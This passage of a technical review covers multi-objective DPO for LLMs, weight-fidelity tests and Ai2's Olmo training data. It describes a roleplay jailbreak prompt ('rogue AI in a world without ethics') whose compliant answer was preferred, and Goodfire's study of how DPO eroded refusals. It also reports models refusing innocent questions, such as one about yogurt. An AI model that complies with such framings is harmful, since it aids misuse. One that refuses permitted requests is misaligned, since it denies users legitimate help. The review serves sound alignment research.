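| The same, with conflicting pairs excluded | 96.3% | 77.0% |
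| GRPO on the average reward | 90.2% | 74.0% |

The second and third rows add newly sampled answers scored by an explicit reward model. Adding these answers produced nearly all the improvement in harmlessness, and filtering for conflict then added 7 points of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on the averaged rewards also did far better than DPO on the original pairs. Much of the poor result from pooling therefore came from the original answers and labels, and an explicit reward model helped whether it was used to select pairs for DPO or to train the model directly.

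### Changing the labels on the same pairs

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the confound with prompt type by building three versions of UltraFeedback that differed only in which aspect of quality, such as honesty or instruction following, supplied each pair's label. The share of labels that contradicted the overall preference was 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the version.

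They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version with ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate was 21.1% with 10% conflict and 16.4% with 30%. Training on a random 30% of the pairs gave 19.6% and 18.8%, respectively, so at the higher level of conflict the model did better with less data. Their own selection method, which kept the 30% of pairs whose labels agreed most strongly with reward models for the other aspects, gave 26.1% and 24.7%.

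This is the cleanest evidence that contradictory labels are harmful in themselves, but the harm shown is to a single measure of overall quality. Zhang and colleagues say that their conflicts come mainly from poor data, not from real trade-offs between the aspects. If so, a contradictory label is a mistake, and removing it loses no useful information. But the same filter applied to helpfulness and harmlessness could remove the cases where a developer most needs the weights to work.

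### When excluding conflicts hurts

The strongest evidence against filtering comes from Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. Their method uses a limited labelling budget by choosing which pairs to label and which objective to ask about. It favours cases where the model's current preference differs most from its estimate of that objective's preference, and pairs that would move the model in directions earlier labels haven't covered.

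The experiments covered three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets with two, four or five objectives. Each run used 1,800 labels. Replacing conflicting pairs with other pairs, while keeping the number of labels the same, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The drop was largest for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. When conflicting pairs were allowed, they made up 50–60% of the pairs the method chose on that dataset, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

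Vu and colleagues explain this with a short argument. Suppose an estimated 90% of people would choose answer A on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. Whatever probability the model gives to A, it must differ from one of these figures by at least 35 percentage points. On a pair where the objectives agree, the model can eventually match both, and further labels then produce no updates. The argument shows that conflicting pairs keep producing updates. It doesn't show that these updates are useful, since they could push the model back and forth, so the case for their usefulness rests on the experiment.

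Several differences between the experiments could explain why this result differs from the decline Li and colleagues found. Vu and colleagues generated fresh answers from the model in training, selected the most informative pairs and combined the objectives with RACO's capped gradient correction. Li and colleagues used fixed answers, chosen only for their share of conflicts. Vu and colleagues also used equal weights throughout, so their experiment doesn't test steerability. Reward models both labelled the data and scored the results, and the reported error ranges come from repeating the evaluation, not the training.

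### Annotator disagreement and label noise

Conflicting pairs are roughly comparable to random labelling errors. If 90% of pairs conflict and the objectives have equal weight, 45% of the pooled labels contradict the helpfulness order. That share falls to 30% when 60% of pairs conflict, and to 15% when 30% conflict.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the error rate in preference labels by 10 points lowered performance by less than 10 points when the rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still improved performance slightly at a 45% error rate but worsened it at 50%. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. This tolerance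 makes sense because random errors shrink the optimal margin without reversing it as long as most labels are right.

Conflicts between objectives, however, are systematic. A harmlessness label contradicts a helpfulness label on particular kinds of request, and always in favour of caution. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label reversals with reversals that systematically favoured shorter answers. Once systematic reversals reached 20%, a method designed to resist noise did worse than ordinary DPO. Experiments with random errors may therefore understate the harm from conflict.

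Real disagreement is harder to study because nobody knows which labels are mistakes. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained DPO on data that included pairs in both orders. Margins rose for majority preferences, but those for minority preferences stayed negative and fell further. When the same pair appears in both orders, one margin is the negative of the other, so raising one necessarily lowers the other.

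*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%. Without further information, however, an annotator who consistently values different things from the others can look careless.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects individual labels during training. If a pair's margin is far below the running average, the method treats the label as reversed and trains towards the other answer. If the margin is close to the average, it can treat the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method beat DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The same rule could cause problems with pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, because it could reverse the labels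 of whichever objective the model had learned less well and so override the developer's weighting of the two.

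## Benchmark sweeps: do trained models follow the chosen weights?

Researchers usually test control over a trade-off with a sweep. They either train a separate model for each of several settings of the objective weights or give one model each setting in turn. They then score the answers to the same held-out prompts and plot the Pareto front.

A plot of the Pareto front doesn't show whether each model matches the weights the developer chose. If someone swapped the labels on the models trained at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the front would look the same, but a developer who asked for a cautious assistant would get the permissive one. Hypervolume, a common one-number summary of a front, wouldn't change either. With two objectives, it is the area between the front and a fixed bad point, so it depends only on where the points lie.

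### A direct test of weight fidelity

A better test uses the same data. Score every model in the sweep under every weight, and check that the model trained at a given weight has the highest weighted total under that weight. In this invented example, a developer has trained three models at different helpfulness weights:

| Model trained at | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at 0.2 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.8 |
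|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

This sweep passes because the model trained at each column's weight has the highest total in that column. If the labels on the first and last models were swapped, the sweep would fail, because the model labelled 0.2 would score 2.6 at that weight while another model scored 7.6.

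Passing the test also fixes the order of the models. Take two weights $v < w$ on helpfulness, and suppose that the model trained at $w$ is more helpful by $a$ and less harmless by $b$. Each model must win under its own weight, so

$$\frac{v}{1-v} \;\le\; \frac{b}{a} \;\le\; \frac{w}{1-w}$$

As the weight on helpfulness increases, helpfulness must therefore rise and harmlessness must fall, and the weights limit the ratio between the two changes. When the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.8, harmlessness should fall by between 1 and 4 units for each unit of helpfulness gained. In the table, it falls by 2.

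The points on a front need not be evenly spaced, although researchers often praise fronts that are. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points when a method maximises a weighted sum. Checking whether the trade-off between neighbouring models matches the chosen weights is a better guide. Suppose a second method produces models scoring 5.5 for helpfulness and 7.2 for harmlessness, 6 and 7, and 6.5 and 6.8. The models are in the right order and evenly spaced, but between the second and third, each unit of helpfulness gained loses only 0.4 units of harmlessness. A developer who wants to weight the two equally, at 0.5, should therefore pick the third model, which is labelled 0.8.

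The second method's models also cover a narrow range. The test can fail to detect this because it compares each model only with others from the same sweep. Adding models trained on a single objective to the comparison would show how much of the possible range a method reaches.

The totals must match the intended meaning of the weight. If the weight is an exchange rate, the scores should be rewards in the units the developer had in mind, minus the KL penalty if training included one. With the penalty, the limits on the exchange rate no longer hold exactly, but the helpfulness score minus the harmlessness score still can't fall as the helpfulness weight rises. If the weight is a share of the vote, as in loss weighting, the totals should be weighted DPO losses on held-out pairs, where lower is better. A method can pass the test with one kind of total and fail it with the other.

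### One model per weight: MODPO

The sweeps by Zhou and colleagues in 2023 came close to a fair test of direct training against reinforcement learning. They designed MODPO to have the same optimum as reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, and trained both at the same weights. In one experiment they also knew the true rewards, because they had relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails pairs with two public reward models and scored the results with the same two models.

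The sweep covered six helpfulness weights from 0 to 1. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reward weighting with reinforcement learning. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can learn to be harmless by refusing. With a stronger KL penalty, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO also beat loss weighting and DPO soups throughout.

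The comparison with loss weighting is hard to interpret as a test of control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning two noisy sets of preferences at once hurts loss weighting. But loss weighting also trains toward a different target, so its model at a weight of 0.8 should reach a different trade-off even after perfect training. The researchers tested each model every tenth of an epoch and removed results that weren't on any front. Their plots label each remaining point with its weight, but they leave out the results in which a model failed to reach a good trade-off.

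In a second experiment, the researchers trained on the original human labels and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of the model before preference training. MODPO again had the better front. It also had the better front on long-form question answering, where they traded overall preference against relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. For that task, they scored the fronts with the same reward models they had used in training.

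In a comparison table, Chen and colleagues wrongly list MODPO as a method that accepts no user weights. The weights appear in MODPO's loss, and Zhou and colleagues varied them in every experiment.

### RACO on summaries

Chen and colleagues swept five weights, from 0.2 to 0.8, and fully retrained a model at each. They compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, a reward-free method from 2025. AMoPO also adds up several preference losses, but it adjusts their weights during training. This may help a neglected objective, but the weights used can then differ from those the user chose.

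The first task used the Reddit summaries, 60% of which have opposite labels for quality and brevity. On both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had the outermost front. At a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved brevity.

These results use the same sigmoid margins as the tests of RACO's cap, averaged over 2,000 held-out pairs. Because the two objectives' values sum to 1 on every fully conflicting pair, a little algebra separates the effect of conflicting pairs from that of agreeing ones. Let $a$ be the average value on agreeing pairs and $c$ the average value for quality on conflicting pairs. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict, the two reported margins are

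$$m_{\mathrm{quality}} = 0.4\,a + 0.6\,c, \qquad m_{\mathrm{brevity}} = 0.4\,a + 0.6\,(1-c)$$

The sum of the two margins is $0.8a + 0.6$, which depends only on the agreeing pairs, and their difference is $1.2c - 0.6$, which depends only on the conflicting ones. Suppose one model has $a = 0.7$ and $c = 0.8$, so its margins are 0.76 and 0.40. Another has $a = 0.9$ and the same $c$, so its margins are 0.84 and 0.48. The second model dominates the first, although they handle conflicts identically.

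To improve both margins, RACO must therefore have learned more from the agreeing pairs. A summary that is both better and shorter is worth having, but improving both margins doesn't show how closely the model follows the chosen weights. When loss weighting raises the quality margin and lowers the brevity margin at a weight of 0.8, it may simply be following that weight.

The measure also saturates too quickly to show how closely $c$ follows the weight. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best solution under loss weighting shifts the log-odds on a conflicting pair by 6.2 at a weight of 0.65 and by 13.9 at 0.8. If the starting model was neutral between the two summaries, the sigmoid converts these shifts to 0.998 and 0.999999.

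On a second task, which traded summary quality against faithfulness to the original post, Chen and colleagues generated new summaries and scored them with two public models. RACO again had the best front, with the clearest lead at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. However, the task may have involved little trade-off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* applied the same two scorers to summaries by Llama 2 7B and found that they ranked 43.6% of pairs in the same order, not far from the 50% expected by chance. On BeaverTails, the paper's helpfulness and harmlessness scorers ranked only 26.1% of pairs in the same order, so gains on one usually came with losses on the other.

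### RACO on safety

For BeaverTails, the researchers trained two sizes of challenge into the comparison by using both instruction-tuned models, which had already had safety training, and base models, which had not. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of each alternative. Each cell gives RACO's win rate against loss weighting, then against AMoPO:

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B instruct | Qwen3-4B base | Gemma 3 4B instruct | Gemma 3 4B base |
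|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9% / 78.9% | 57.8% / 43.4% | 47.6% / 45.8% | 57.8% / 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% / 59.0% | 64.5% / 49.4% | 48.8% / 47.0% | 59.0% / 71.1% |
| 0.8 | 53.0% / 66.3% | 53.6% / 54.2% | 54.8% / 63.9% | 70.5% / 76.5% |

RACO won more than half the time in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and its win rate averaged 57% against loss weighting and 60% against AMoPO. The test set was probably small, since all 24 win rates are, to within rounding, multiples of 1/166, as 83 prompts would produce if a tie counted as half a win. With 83 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so only nine of the 24 results would differ clearly from 50%, three of them in comparisons with loss weighting.

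The win rates don't measure how closely a model follows its chosen weight, because the judge's instructions put harmlessness first regardless of that weight. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a model could win by being more cautious than the user wanted. RACO's average win rate was highest at this weight, at 62%, compared with 58% at a weight of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues also plotted helpfulness and harmlessness scores from the dataset's own public scorers, and RACO generally had the better front. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, that trade raises the weighted total only if the gain in helpfulness is more than four times the loss in harmlessness. The paper doesn't report the weighted totals needed to tell whether the models followed the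 weights in this way.

In one sample exchange with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user describes a plan to break an annoying man's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model calls it a great plan, while the RACO model tells the user not to do it and suggests talking to the man. Few people would want the AMoPO answer at any weight. In another example at the same weight, a user asks for slang terms for adult films. The AMoPO model lists them, while the RACO model declines and discusses film criticism instead. The researchers count this as a success for RACO because it preserves harmlessness, but a developer who had put 80% of the weight on helpfulness might reasonably prefer the list.

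RACO's models respond to the weight in some cases. When asked for an explicit sex scene, the model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence, while the model with a weight of 0.5 refused but offered to write a romantic scene. On a harmless question about accidentally kicking a classmate, the two gave almost the same advice, which is reasonable because the objectives hardly conflict there.

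### Putting the weight into the model

Training one model per weight is expensive, and users can choose only from the weights that someone has trained. The alternative is a single model that takes the weight as an input. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, apply this idea to direct training. At each step, their method draws a weight vector $w$ at random, feeds it to the model and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses for that draw. Over the whole of training, this minimises

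$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{L}_k\big(\theta; w\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which training draws the weights. In language models, the researchers convert the weights into a mask over a learned prefix, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

If the model could behave independently at every weight, minimising this average would minimise the loss at each weight, and any $p$ that covered every weight would work equally well. A real model shares parameters across weights, so it fits the weights that $p$ samples often better than those it samples rarely. This makes $p$ another hidden influence on the trade-off, like the mix of comparisons in ordinary DPO.

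Ren and colleagues also prove that users can change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The DPO loss depends on the model only through $\beta$ times its change from the reference model, so multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ divides the best change by $c$. In terms of the scores $s$ that the model gives to answers,

$$s_{c\beta} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{c}\,s_{\beta}$$

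A user can double the penalty by averaging the trained model's scores with the reference model's. The user can then set the balance between objectives separately from how far the model moves from where it started.

A second version lets users set a different $\beta$ for each objective. This adds flexibility but makes the objective weights harder to interpret. Suppose a user weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally but sets $\beta$ to 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. If each objective gives a pair one label and the two labels disagree, their gradients cancel only when the log-odds have shifted by about 4.2 towards the helpful answer. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the helpful answer becomes about 67 times as likely as the harmless one, despite the equal weights.

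The researchers compare methods by hypervolume. Like any front, hypervolume can show that the conditioned model offers good trade-offs, but not that it gives the right trade-off for each choice of weights.

### MO-ODPO

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write the weights into the prompt as text and let the model generate its own training pairs. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps:

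1. Draw a set of weights and add them to the start of the prompt.
2. Sample two answers from the model.
3. Score both answers with one reward model per objective, after scaling the scores to roughly the range from 0 to 1.
4. Label the answer with the higher weighted total as the winner.
5. Update the model on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

The weights determine how much helpfulness can offset a loss of harmlessness when the method chooses a winner, but the resulting label doesn't record the size of the winner's lead. Take the earlier pair in which answer A is more helpful by 1 and less harmless by 5, and assume the scaled scores differ in the same ratio. A wins only when the helpfulness weight is above 0.83. It loses at both 0.2 and 0.8, so this pair gives the model no reason to behave differently at those two weights. The model has to learn to follow the weights from a variety of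 pairs whose winners change at different weights.

The researchers tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 at 11 weights, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Reddit summaries. Its front had evenly spread points and dominated those of three alternatives: averaging the parameters of models trained by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt, and supervised training on answers labelled with their reward scores. It didn't dominate the front produced by averaging the parameters of two specialist models trained with online DPO. That front reached the highest score on each objective and covered a very wide range, but MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs in the middle. The researchers show steerability in plots and don't quantify it.

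Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 answers generated with a weight of 0.8 on either objective and 0.2 on the other. A method won if its answer was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than its competitors'. Using Gemini as the judge avoids relying on the training reward models, but the rule for wins doesn't account for the weights. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, an answer that is far more helpful and slightly less harmless wouldn't count as a win, even though it should be preferred.

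In one example at that weight, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. The model trained with MO-ODPO advises against it and lists the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning explains how to prepare a false CV. Gupta and colleagues prefer the first answer because it balances both objectives. They acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it.

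### Which weights to train on

Gupta and colleagues found that steerability depends strongly on how often training uses each weight. They drew weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Values below 1 make extreme weights more likely, 1 makes all weights equally likely, and higher values make balanced weights more likely. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, low values produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, high values produced nearly the same behaviour at every weight. The best value was 1.0 for the helpfulness and harmlessness data and 0.7 for summaries.

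*Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, reports the same sensitivity with reinforcement learning. Of three fixed distributions over the weights, the one concentrated near equal weights worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness. The paper's method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. Before each update, it samples answers at various weights, finds the weights where the weighted score is low, and makes them more common in the next batch. It then trains the model with PPO on the weighted reward, so it is not a direct method.

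MAESTRO aims to protect the worst case, since an average can hide poor results at a minority of weights. If a change to the model gains 1 point at 90% of the weights but loses 1 point at the 10% where the model was already weakest, the average rises by 0.8 points even though the worst case gets worse.

However, a low score doesn't always mean that the model can improve. In the invented table, every model is the best available for its weight, yet the scores are 7.6, 6.5 and 7.4. The middle score is lowest because a compromise can't excel at either objective. MAESTRO would tend to concentrate on the middle weight, even though its model can't be improved. Targeting the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but would require knowing that score.

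Two of the paper's metrics come closer than a plot to testing whether models follow their weights, because they score each model under the weight it received. One is the average of these scores over the whole sweep, and the other is the score at the worst-served weight. In the invented table, swapping the labels on the two outer models would leave the hypervolume unchanged but cut the average from 7.2 to 4.2.

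Here are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs at 11 weights. The last column adds two of the paper's figures, the lowest score and the gap between lowest and highest:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average score at stated weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
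| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |

Bone Soups merges models trained on uneven mixtures of the objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target reward scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the weights into a small set of added parameters. MAESTRO has the highest average score and by far the highest worst-case score. But MAESTRO doesn't exceed 1.92 at any weighting, while Bone Soups reaches 2.41 at its best one, so a user who wanted that weighting would have been better off with Bone Soups.

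On summaries, the two kinds of metric rank the methods differently. Panacea has the smallest hypervolume of the five methods (0.79) but the highest average score at the stated weight (0.67). MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume (1.48) but a lower average score (0.60).

These averages still combine how good the models are with how well they follow the weight. A model that scored 8 on both objectives and ignored the weight would average 8, beating the faithful sweep in the invented table. Measuring fidelity separately requires comparing each model with the best alternative at the same weight. The paper notes that the gap between its shared model and models trained separately for each weight would show part of the performance lost by sharing. In its plots, MAESTRO matches or exceeds these separate models, but its tables of metrics leave them out. The comparison doesn't include multi-objective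 decoding.

The clearest advantage of a shared model is that it needs less compute. Covering 11 weights took MAESTRO 8.95 GPU-hours, while training a separate model for each weight took 101.94. The shared model's ability to follow weights also carried over to a pair of objectives it wasn't trained on. When the prompt named the new pair, the model's scores covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's.

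MO-ODPO did badly in the same study. The researchers reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B, training only a small adapter, and the points on its front stayed close together even after more epochs. They attribute this to their setup, since Gupta and colleagues obtained a wide front when they trained all the parameters of a larger model. They suggest that the method needs a starting model whose answers already differ on both objectives, because otherwise changing the weight never changes which answer in a pair wins. But their two scorers ranked about three-quarters of the answer pairs they examined in opposite orders. If the pairs used to train MO-ODPO were similar, changing the weight could have changed many winners, and the failure needs another explanation.

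### Reward models as labellers and judges

Removing the reward model from the loss doesn't remove it from the experiment. The studies differ in where they still rely on one:

| Method | Where the weight enters | Reward models in training | Scoring of the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Loss, one model per weight | Score all objectives but one; also relabel pairs in the synthetic test | Mostly the same reward models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human labels |
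| Loss weighting, AMoPO, RACO | Loss or gradient, one model per weight | None in the loss | Log-probabilities, public reward models and GPT-5.1 |
| MO-ODPO | Prompt, one model | Label every pair | The same reward models; Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| MAESTRO | Prompt, one model | Supply the reward | The same reward models, then different ones |

When the same reward model is used for training and evaluation, a sweep can show that a method follows the weights according to that model's scores, but not that the scores measure the intended objective. *Which Preferences to Train On?* checked this by rescoring the existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead on both helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that it had overfit to its original reward models.

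The new scorers also exposed a fault that affected every method trained on Anthropic's data. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new harmlessness scorer penalised these refusals, and scores on both objectives got worse at these weights. The original scorer had rewarded the refusals, so by its scores alone the models would have seemed to follow their instructions.

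## Records of large training runs

In the most fully published recipes for general-purpose assistants, the DPO stage has no weights for separate objectives. Developers give each pair of responses one label and minimise one loss. They adjust the balance between helpfulness, safety, length and skill by other means, such as changing the prompts or choosing among finished models. The best records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Tülu and Olmo models.

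### Who labels the pairs

*Tulu 3* (2024) places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a maths answer is right. According to the RLHF Book, the answers in the preference pairs came from a pool of 22 models, and GPT-4o judged them.

*Olmo 3* (2025) adds a method that needs no judge. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred answer, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the rejected one. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a clear gap in quality matters more than how good either answer is. Further training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate the large model's answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. The report also lists SmolLM3, another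 open model, as having a DPO stage but no reinforcement learning.

For its non-reasoning Instruct models, Ai2 combined these pairs with others judged by GPT-4.1. The judged pairs were no better than those from the previous generation until the team included weak models in the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The combination gave the best average, 60.4, against 57.6 for delta learning alone. None of the nine benchmarks in that average measures safety, so safety had no weight in this comparison, although Ai2 tested it elsewhere.

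### Setting the balance without weights

The final Instruct dataset has 259,922 pairs, and about a tenth of the prompts come from safety collections. The team tried adding and removing different kinds of prompts, designed nine mixes by hand, and kept the one that tested best. They also capped prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35%. They wrote in a footnote that anyone who had read these prompts for a month would do the same.

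Increasing the share of prompts for a skill doesn't reliably improve that skill. Adding code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks, apparently because the paired answers didn't differ in the right way. If the frequency of comparisons acts as an unstated weight, as the theorems on limited models suggest, developers can't assume they know whether increasing it will help or hurt the skill.

The amount of data also affects the balance. Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME, the maths competition, were still improving at that point. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

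Preferred answers tended to be longer, so the team controlled length by keeping only those pairs in the chat and multi-turn data whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores, but the staff who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the team chose usability over the higher scores. The model trained to give shorter answers later did better in reinforcement learning, at least at 7 billion parameters, possibly because it made better use of a fixed length limit.

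Scores after each stage show how much the balance moved:

| Model and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 32B Instruct, chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Instruct, maths (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| 7B Instruct, safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B Instruct, chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
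| 7B Instruct, maths (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

DPO greatly improved the larger model's chat performance but lowered its safety score by about three points. The smaller model's safety score hardly changed until reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has its own data mix. Each prompt has a reward suited to its type, so the balance between objectives depends on the number of prompts of each type rather than on a weighted sum of rewards. When Ai2 trained a model only on precise instruction following, its instruction scores rose but its chat scores fell, which mixed training avoided. When Ai2 extended reinforcement learning on its 32B reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, even though safety isn't one of the four prompt categories, while the chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

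Developers make the last adjustment to the trade-off between objectives when they choose a checkpoint. Ai2 ranked the Instruct models from reinforcement learning by average benchmark score, then checked answer length and tried the models by hand, described in the report as a "vibe test". Averaging also weights the objectives, since an objective counts for more if more benchmarks measure it.

Merging plays only a small part in this recipe. For the reasoning model, the team merged two supervised checkpoints trained at different learning rates, but not to balance competing objectives. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes a newer pattern in which developers train a specialist for each domain and then distil the specialists into one model, and he lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. The balance between objectives would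 then depend partly on how much each specialist contributes.

### How Goodfire traced a loss of safety

In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used these open materials to find out why preference training made models comply with more harmful requests. The research itself dates from June. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined the Olmo 3 preference data, called Dolci, before training on it. Their main method works as follows:

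1. Start from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no DPO. Train a sparse autoencoder on it, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept.
2. Run every preference pair through the model and record which features are active in each answer. Group features that tend to occur together.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won. Otherwise the grouping would already contain the result.
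4. Within each group of pairs, measure whether a concept appears more in the winners than in the losers, compared with the rest of the dataset. Keep only effects with the same direction in both halves of the data.
5. Read the pairs behind the strongest effects.

The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. A version that looked for changes on particular kinds of prompt was less accurate, at 58%. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for other requests.

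Some of the preference pairs clearly rewarded compliance over refusal. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt in which the user casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer in an unnamed substance. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, a model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a supposed thriller, but after DPO it tried to help.

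The same shift appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, two Olmo models and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. DPO also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous, which most developers would welcome. So training had moved the models from caution towards helpfulness in general, with both benefits and drawbacks, although nobody had set a weight to produce this change.

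Labels for overall quality can easily cause this. If a large model goes along with a fictional framing and a small one refuses, delta learning marks the compliant answer as preferred. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Tülu 3 model trained on an older dataset. An explicit reward model fitted to the same pairs would probably have learned to favour compliance too. Similarly, the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on pooled labels scored some harmful answers above safe ones.

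Other evidence supports the finding. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the 7B Instruct model increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO. They could also predict changes in values from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Goodfire studied a similar behaviour in the older OLMo 2 7B, using a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity) to flag the preference pairs behind it. Retraining without these pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their labels swapped reduced it by 78%.

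### The fix and its cost

Bhalla and colleagues compared three remedies: removing the offending pairs, altering the model's internal activity during training, and reward shaping. Reward shaping was the only one that fairly consistently produced the wanted pattern across models, with more refusals of harmful requests and few refusals of harmless ones. It adds a score for a concept, here refusal, to the reward, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. If $z$ is the margin and $\Delta s$ is the preferred answer's refusal score minus the rejected answer's, the loss on a pair becomes

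$$-\log\sigma\big(z - \lambda\,\Delta s\big)$$

In an invented example, the complying answer wins 73% of the comparisons in a group of similar pairs, and its refusal score is 1 lower than the refusing answer's. Ordinary DPO would settle at a margin of 1 in favour of complying. With shaping, the best margin is $1-\lambda$, so a shaping strength of $\lambda = 1.5$ gives −0.5 and the model learns to refuse. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen a behaviour beyond what the data support, whereas removing the pairs could only take away the push towards compliance.

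The loss has the same form as MODPO's, but uses a score read from the model's own activity instead of a harmlessness reward model. The strength $\lambda$ acts as the ratio of the two objective weights. The researchers had to bring back an explicit score and, in effect, an explicit weight to repair a trade-off that nobody had stated.

Bhalla and colleagues report that reward shaping kept much, but not all, of the accuracy that DPO had added on Ai2's general benchmark suite, and that changing $\lambda$ moved the model along a frontier between refusing harmful requests and general accuracy. Goodfire describes the performance gain more favorably, as similar to ordinary DPO's. When the researchers used the same method to make a model more playful, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to $\lambda$.

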